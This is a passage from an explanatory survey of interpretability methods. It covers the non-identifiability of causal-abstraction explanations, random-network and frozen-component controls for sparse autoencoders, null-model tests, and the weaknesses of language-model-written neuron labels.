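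### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as two systems of variables, in which some variables determine others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some alignment map, changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

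In one task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that psychologists use this task to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. A two-step algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (*P*) and whether the second pair matches (*Q*), then checks whether *P* equals *Q*.

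Suppose only the first pair matches in the base input, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the first pair doesn't match. If *P* takes its value from the source, both *P* and *Q* are false and the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". If the network also answers "yes" when the researcher patches the part meant to represent *P*, the swap counts as a success when computing the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

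Geiger and colleagues divide the alignment map into two stages. First, an invertible function translates each activation into new coordinates, from which the original can always be recovered. The researcher then assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable and ignores the rest. How much a high IIA proves depends on which translations the researcher allows. DAS allows rotations, which turn the axes without stretching anything.

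### When the evidence fits more than one answer

A café bill for one coffee and one cake comes to £7. The prices could be £3 and £4, £4 and £3, or many other pairs, so the bill doesn't determine them. A second bill, £14 for two coffees and two cakes, doesn't help, because every pair of prices that fits the first bill also fits this one. But if two coffees and one cake come to £10, the coffee must cost £3 and the cake £4. Assuming that everything costs the same would also have given us a single pair of prices, but they would have been wrong.

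Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that can pass the chosen test.

### The alignment theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that explanations are not identifiable when the alignment map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

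- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The researchers prove that this holds with probability 1 for a standard kind of language model with random weights.
- **Reachable answers.** At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it.
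- **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

None of these requires the network to contain the algorithm's steps.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first rewrites every activation that occurs on a real input in new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole activation. A single coordinate therefore determines the input, and so the value of any variable in the algorithm.

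A swap combines coordinates from different runs, which creates descriptions that no input produces. The proof assigns each of these descriptions to an unused activation on which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. An unused activation is always available, because each answer has uncountably many activations and there are only countably many swaps.

As a small example, suppose a network computes the XOR of two bits and has a different hidden activation for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can label these activations (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), where the first coordinate represents the algorithm's intermediate variable and the second represents everything else. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, so it can create twelve new labels, such as (3, 1).

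Now compare two algorithms for XOR. Algorithm A stores the first bit, then computes the XOR of the stored bit and the second bit. Algorithm B stores whether both bits are 1, then returns 1 if at least one bit is 1 and the stored value is "no". They agree on every ordinary input but not after every swap:

| Base | Source | New label | Answer from A | Answer from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 |
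| 01 | 10 | (3, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 00 | (1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 00 | (1, 4) | 1 | 1 |

We make A pass by assigning the label (3, 1) to an unused activation on which the network outputs 1, and B by choosing one on which it outputs 0. After we do this for all twelve labels, each algorithm has an IIA of 100% under its own map, although the two disagree on seven of the twelve swaps. The network and its four normal activations are the same in both cases. Only the map differs, and it is now a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs.

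Checking whether the patched activations look abnormal might not expose this. Small changes to a normal activation don't change the network's answer, so the unused activations can be as close to normal ones as we like.

### High scores on untrained networks

Training may fail to find a map even when one exists. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, up to invertible neural networks, and measured IIA on held-out examples.

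The first experiment used the task with two pairs of objects, on a network with three layers of 16 units that solved it almost perfectly. With rotations, the IIA of the two-step algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that *P* and *Q* are easier to find earlier in the network. With complex maps, the IIA was near its maximum in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

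The results on the indirect-object task were more extreme. The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named and uses this to choose the recipient. Complex maps reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training.

The theorem doesn't cover these random networks, because they don't solve the task. They are separate evidence, and more troubling in practice than the theorem. A network that has learned nothing about names can't be following an algorithm for choosing between them. But a powerful map can do the missing computation, because every patched activation passes through it on the way back into the network.

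The researchers describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since building it takes complete information about the network and its inputs. The trained maps are harder to dismiss as overfitting, because they succeeded on examples they weren't trained on. However, IIA was low when the test sentences contained only new names, so what the maps had learned carried over to new sentences about familiar names but not to unfamiliar names. An ordinary held-out test set is therefore too easy for maps this flexible.

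Training didn't make every algorithm pass, either. One algorithm for the task with pairs copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% on the trained network with every kind of map. The complex map fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but on 1.28 million it didn't get above 55%, even on the training data. The researchers think the map lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

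### Listing every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for rival explanations in two ways.

In one search that began with circuits, the researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they went through the units layer by layer and listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with each unit's activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

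The other search started from two algorithms for XOR. The researchers tried matching the algorithms' intermediate steps to every possible group of units. Both algorithms had matches with an IIA of 100%, and 159 of these remained in total after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

A second XOR network shows how one unit can have several interpretations. In some interpretations of the network, one unit computes "not both bits are 1" and its neighbour computes "neither bit is 1". A unit in the next layer can then be read as an OR of these two signals or as a copy of the first. The two readings differ only when the first signal is false and the second is true, which would require both bits to be 1 and neither to be 1. No input can produce that combination, so ordinary runs can't distinguish the readings. A researcher could create it by patching the two units from different inputs, but this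 would test the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary runs.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad, so the totals probably make the explanations seem more different than they are. For the second network, the successful formulas included "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which are the same rule. A perfect circuit is also counted again if adding a connection never changes an answer. Many of the differences are still substantial, since the 85 circuits don't all use the same units.

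The researchers then repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and their units, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

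### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest reply to the theorem is to forbid complicated maps. If a network stores a variable along a direction, the next layer can read it with a weighted sum, so it is reasonable to look there. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and much else, and a rotation was enough to find *P* and *Q* in a network trained on pairs. But the researchers in these studies assumed that the variables they were looking for would be linear, so their successes can't show how many variables are nonlinear. In one known exception, small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the magnitude of an activation rather than its direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

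Even if the assumption holds, false explanations can pass the test with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberately absurd rule, that a verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. Under this rule, "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". The language model tested, Pythia-1B, follows normal English agreement. Yet with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the verb the rule predicts, including on held-out sentences.

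The map can do this if one direction separates the inputs by gender and another changes the verb, even if the model never connects the two. Suppose the directions are at right angles, the genders are 2 units apart along the first, and the verb changes after a shift of 4 units along the second. A patch along a rotated axis can shift the activation by at most 1 unit along the verb direction, less than the 4 needed. A general linear map can also stretch, so that changing the gender coordinate by 2 moves the activation 4 units along the verb direction. The researchers prove that such a map exists whenever the groups are separated cleanly enough, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

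They call the combination a parasite feature. The illusions that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case, in which one direction is disconnected from the output and the other is dormant. A parasite feature can also combine two directions that the model normally uses for other purposes.

The same problem affected an explanation that researchers take seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The benchmark MIB includes the hypothesis that language models do this too. A successful swap takes "no carry" from 18 + 11 and changes the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the swaps worked well with the more flexible map.

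Sutter, Yao and colleagues then tested this explanation more strictly than IIA does. When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. But the researchers could also use the supposed carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would not be possible with a real carry.

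They also moved activations to many points across the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For normal subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the prompts differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. This test is more informative than swapping because it shows whether the values that distinguish the inputs also determine the output. The model may still represent the carry in another way, perhaps nonlinearly.

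### Preferring simpler maps

Researchers could count complexity against an explanation instead of banning complex maps. The results on the 410-million-parameter model give this some support. The most complex map had a near-perfect IIA before training and at every stage of it. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's progress at the task, so it seems to depend more on what the model has learned.

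It is unclear how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, for example whether a linear map with an IIA of 90% is better evidence than a slightly nonlinear one with 98%. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they lean towards the linear account of their own results but can't justify this formally. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never settled it. In the XOR case, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

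### Requiring explanations to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but question what it undermines. They connect it to an older philosophical debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that physical systems trivially implement computations if the definition is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues keep a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm but demand more of an explanation.

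They illustrate the distinction with a circuit for the task with pairs. One unit records whether the first pair matches, but no other part of the circuit uses its output. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects. If *P* is the first unit's value and *Q* is whether the two units agree, the final answer is always whether *P* equals *Q*, as in the two-step algorithm. The circuit therefore implements that algorithm under the permissive definition, even though a researcher can change *P* without changing *Q* only by rewriting what the second unit computes.

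Few people would say that this explains how the circuit works. Geiger and colleagues attribute that intuition to our expectation that good explanations predict behaviour beyond the cases we have studied. If a child really judges each pair and then compares the judgements, she should still succeed when the second pair is arrows instead of faces. We have no reason to expect this of the odd circuit. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered tasks.

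Generalisation is a better standard than a high IIA, but its value as evidence depends on how new the cases are. The absurd gender rule still held on unseen sentences, and the maps for random networks failed only when the names changed. Generalisation counts as evidence only when the new cases are ones on which a lookup table or a parasite feature would probably fail.

### Accepting more than one explanation

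Some explanations can coexist because they describe the same mechanism in different amounts of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that a useful summary of it can also be true. Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions.

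That doesn't account for most of the rivals in the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues held the level of detail fixed. Whether the rivals matter depends on the purpose. Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the network's answers. But disabling the computation requires knowing which parts the full network relies on, and a circuit that works well alone may not include all of them.

### What remains open for large models

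The theorem concerns which maps exist, so it doesn't give *f*, the first section's term for the share of false explanations that pass in practice. If any invertible map were allowed and a researcher could always find the best one, *f* would be 100% for algorithms that give the right answers, and passing would provide no evidence. With maps that researchers can train, *f* is lower and depends on the map, the data and the rival algorithms. A failure can also be informative, as when researchers couldn't find the carry using rotations.

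The exhaustive counts come from networks with only a handful of units. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A large language model has far more units and also learns far more tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

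## Comparisons with random networks and random features

Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that a perfect score can mean little by testing their alignment maps on language models with random weights. This was a random control, in which researchers repeat an analysis on a system that cannot have learned the structure the analysis claims to find. If a method produces convincing labels for 90 of 100 features in a trained network but also for 88 of 100 in a random one, the first result is weak evidence that the labels describe something the network learned. A random control estimates the first section's *f*, the share of false explanations that pass, but only for explanations that are false because the network has learned nothing.

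### A dead salmon and other early controls

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that analyses standard at the time found places in the brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. These analyses tested each of the thousands of small volumes in a scan without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise give about 500 significant results.

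In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, by randomising the network's weights. Some of the maps still looked plausible. A bird's outline is in the photograph regardless of the network, so a map that traces it can look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned.

Probes, which read information from activations, need a different control. A flexible probe trained to predict each word's part of speech may learn the answers from its own training instead of finding them in the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the probe on a control task, in which every word has a random label. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks is better evidence about the network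 than its accuracy on the real task alone.

### What SAE training rewards

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation in two steps. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present and sets most of these strengths to zero. A decoder stores one direction for each feature, multiplies it by the feature's strength, and adds up the results. For an activation *h*, with strengths *z* and reconstruction *ĥ*:

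*z* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

Each *W* is a table of learned weights, each *b* is a list of learned constants, and σ sets negative or weak values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* + α × penalty for active features

where α sets how much sparsity matters. Some SAEs do without the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest strengths.

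Researchers often report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. A high explained variance with few active features shows that the dictionary's training achieved its goals. It is weak evidence that the features are the network's own, because many different dictionaries could achieve the same goals.

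In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) saw a sign of this while training an SAE. After 5% of training, most features still pointed close to their random starting directions, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They also found that SAEs could reconstruct artificial activations well while missing most of the true features.

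Three other common scores measure things that training doesn't directly reward:

- **Label score.** One language model labels a feature after reading texts that activate it, and a model then uses the label to predict where else the feature is active.
- **Sparse probing.** The researcher picks the feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as good and bad reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies texts by itself.
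- **Causal editing.** The researcher changes feature strengths so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still answers that people in Paris speak French.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

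| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before any training |
| Fully randomised | Random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the learned numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Noise control | The trained model, but with new random numbers for a token every time it occurs |

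For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and calculated label scores. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores matched less closely in the smallest models. Explained variance was generally closer between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the noise control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

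One common score measures how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. This score was no use for the comparison because a random model predicts text badly with either one.

The versions did differ in how many tokens each feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a feature responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was usually lower and did not show the same rise. Features in the randomised models that responded to many tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and had good labels.

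### Why random networks have features that are easy to label

The features that Heap and colleagues list from the largest model suggest why the label scores matched. At step 0, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". In the fully randomised model, a feature was active on "Stark", whether the text was about the city of Starkville or the superhero Tony Stark. A random network still gives a token the same starting numbers each time it appears, and an SAE can detect traces of them in later layers. The noise control removes this consistency, which is probably why its label scores fell so far.

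A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* noted that single-token features are the easiest to label, because a language model can readily predict where "active on this token" applies. The commenter also quoted a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights. Many features responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

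An average score can hide the difference between a trained network and a random one. Suppose that 80% of the features in both networks respond to single tokens and score 0.9. The other 20% score 0.8 in the trained network and 0.6 in the random one. The averages are then 0.88 and 0.84, although the scores of the features that reflect learning differ by 0.2.

Random layers can also preserve structure beyond single tokens. If an activation is the sum 2*a* + 3*b* of two directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives 2(*Wa*) + 3(*Wb*), a sum of two new directions with the same strengths. An SAE can therefore find a sparse description after the multiplication if there was one before. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could even make structureless inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the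 results for Pythia.

An SAE may describe a random network correctly. "Active on 'Stark'" can be true of a feature in a network that has learned nothing, but it would be a mistake to cite the label's score as evidence that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well find more in trained networks, and object only to treating the average scores as proof of it. Another commenter in the forum discussion concluded, more worryingly, that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

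Other comparisons do show a difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, may not match the sparse structure of the data the way many concepts in language do.

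Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starts. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Removing features that recurred in nearly every run damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many features that almost never recurred. Recurrence is therefore a sign that a feature matters, but it doesn't show that the network learned the feature, because the runs share the same data and training goals.

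### Random parts inside the SAE

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping a trained network and restricting parts of the SAE to random values. Their control therefore doesn't test whether the network learned anything. It tests whether a good score shows that the SAE found the right features. They used three baselines:

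- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine which activations each feature responds to. Training sets only the threshold for being active and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

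The main comparison used layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each activation there has 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. These are the results for one popular type of SAE, averaged over three runs:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
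| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their baselines as scoring 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which also nearly matched the trained SAE's label score. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

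Even the frozen decoder contained some information about the network, because the researchers drew its random directions from a distribution with the same overall shape as real activations. They did this because it worked better than choosing all directions with equal probability.

The near-match in sparse probing still counts against that score. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will happen to separate positive reviews from negative ones fairly well, and the test picks the best. The chosen feature does carry information about the reviews, but this doesn't make it one of the units the network computes with.

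It is less clear that the trained and random features are equally good at probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one unchanged SAE five times on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The scores varied so much that a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs is unreliable, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is only 0.03. Averaging three runs reduces the noise, but similar scores can still hide a real difference. Chanin found that using 113 datasets instead of 5 made the test able to detect differences as small as 0.004.

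The gap is also larger with five features instead of one. The fully trained SAE scored 0.85, the frozen decoder 0.80 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues consider the gaps to the best baselines modest, but here the soft-frozen decoder scored clearly below the fully trained SAE.

In another layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, the match in editing scores is less informative because the fully trained SAEs barely succeeded at editing. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in these layers. One frozen decoder scored 0.49, even though its explained variance was 0.

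### How far a soft-frozen feature can move

The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline overall, but it is also the least random. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even the best match among 73,728 random features would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given direction. But a feature that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

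Korznikov and colleagues argue that these features are still too restricted to represent the network's true ones. They calculate that the probability of any random starting direction being within the allowed distance of a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close matches, but not partial matches with a similarity of 0.6.

They also repeated the experiment with stricter limits. The last row here is the frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions as the soft-frozen ones:

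| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to a direction at right angles | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The soft-frozen decoder's editing score shows that an SAE can edit well when every feature is still mostly random, which is a problem for anyone who treats each feature as a concept the network has. But reconstruction and editing get much worse when the features are completely frozen, so even small learned changes in direction seem to matter, and the score isn't evidence that random features are as good as learned ones. Sparse probing barely depends on how far the features can move during training, and frozen features do slightly better than soft-frozen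 ones.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap on each score separately.

### Treating explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general framework for such comparisons. The researcher first specifies which questions about the network an explanation should answer, such as what the network will output after a particular ablation. She also specifies which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is the allowed one with the lowest average error:

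error of an explanation = average, over the questions, of the distance between its answer and the network's

Existing scores fit this description. For example, if the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1, the interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the average error. A circuit search or a probe then estimates the best explanation from limited data. Like any estimate, the result needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with the result expected if the claim were false.

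For that comparison, the researcher runs the same method on *B* null models, which are systems that lack the structure in question, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If the real network beats all of 20 null models, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The position paper applies this test to probes. Probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

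A third test used probes that predict the location of places from their names. The researchers kept the learned token embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised its later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers. This control separates what the later layers contribute from what the embeddings already contain.

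### What each null model can rule out

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular data, random start or settings, or on running many tests without correction, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification.** None of the allowed explanations fits the network well.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
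- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read a concept, for example, and reports that the network computes it.

Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models help most with the mismatch between measurement and claim. Which mismatch they detect depends on what they randomise:

| Null model | What a clearly better result on the real network counts against |
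|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the text are enough to produce the result |
| Learned embeddings, other weights random | The result comes entirely from the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | The result would be as good for any choice of axes |
| Shuffled labels | The probe could fit arbitrary labels equally well |
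| Partly trained network | The result was already there at an earlier stage of training |

A badly chosen null can be useless. Rotating the activations preserves all distances and angles, so a linear probe can do just as well afterwards. Comparing the original activations with rotated ones therefore makes sense for testing a claim about single units, but not for testing a claim that some direction encodes sentiment.

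Beating a fully random network is also a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A random network can't name the capital of France, so it would fail the patching test whether H is supposed to carry the country or the name of the capital. The comparison therefore doesn't help decide between these two explanations.

Comparisons with null models do little to resolve non-identifiability. In the paper's smallest example, two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with either unit alone is perfectly faithful, as in the earlier example of a model with two routes to the answer. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two circuits are the same size. A new intervention does help. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts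 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both.

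## Explanations written in words and graded by language models

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features for a single layer, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels and grade them. These grades were about as high for some networks with random weights as for trained ones. Newer systems skip features and translate a whole activation into a paragraph. In both cases, a plausible text may reflect the world knowledge of the model that wrote it more than the network being explained.

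### How a label gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled single units, which researchers often call neurons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect the passages that most activate a neuron.
2. Show these passages to a language model, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and have it write a short label, such as "years".
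3. Give only the label and some test passages to a language model, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

GPT-4 wrote and graded labels for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

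Even a high score can hide a label that is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five of the neuron's top passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. A random passage exposes the mistake only if it contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five will is

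1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The label therefore gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Suppose the researcher instead collects ordinary passages that fit the label, half with "2000" and half with "2001". The neuron is inactive on the "2001" passages, so the label is wrong for half of the passages.

Mixing top and random passages also makes it possible to score well without a label. In OpenAI's files, the top passages come first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none elsewhere. Its average correlation over 400 neurons was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. Chen devised the rule after examining the data, which gives it an advantage, but the rule uses neither the label nor the words in the passages.

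### Early tests of labels in BERT and GPT-2

Researchers found the problem with top passages before anyone automated the procedure. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's last layer. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set would have suggested a different, convincing label.

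Two people looked for a pattern in each group of ten sentences, without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions and 4 of 29 groups of random sentences. The low rate for random sentences shows that the patterns were not just imagined, but random directions had them about as often as neurons did. Across four datasets, neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

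Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore often close together and have something in common, but what they share can differ between datasets. Some words did become steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction in all four datasets, so BERT also has directions with more general meanings. The researchers recommended testing every label on several datasets.

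Huang and colleagues audited 300 of GPT-4's labels, all with scores of at least 0.8. They measured two kinds of error:

- **Precision** is the share of test sentences fitting the label on which the neuron was active. The average was 0.64.
- **Recall** is the share of test sentences activating the neuron that fit the label. The average was 0.50.

One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels did contain information, since they averaged 0.56 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0. The test was strict because it counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, but GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest responses.

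The labels did worse in causal tests. Huang and colleagues grouped neurons whose labels concerned the same concept, such as numbers or locations, and patched their activations between prompts in tasks that depend on the concept. On most tasks, patching these neurons changed the answers about as often as patching random neurons. Neurons chosen by measuring which activations went with the concept had much larger effects, so the layers contained relevant neurons that the labels did not identify. However, they found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so single neurons may be the wrong parts to label.

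### Newer scores and what they still miss

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders, and they often score the labels with yes-or-no questions instead of token-by-token predictions. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a system from the research group EleutherAI made scoring about 150 times cheaper this way.

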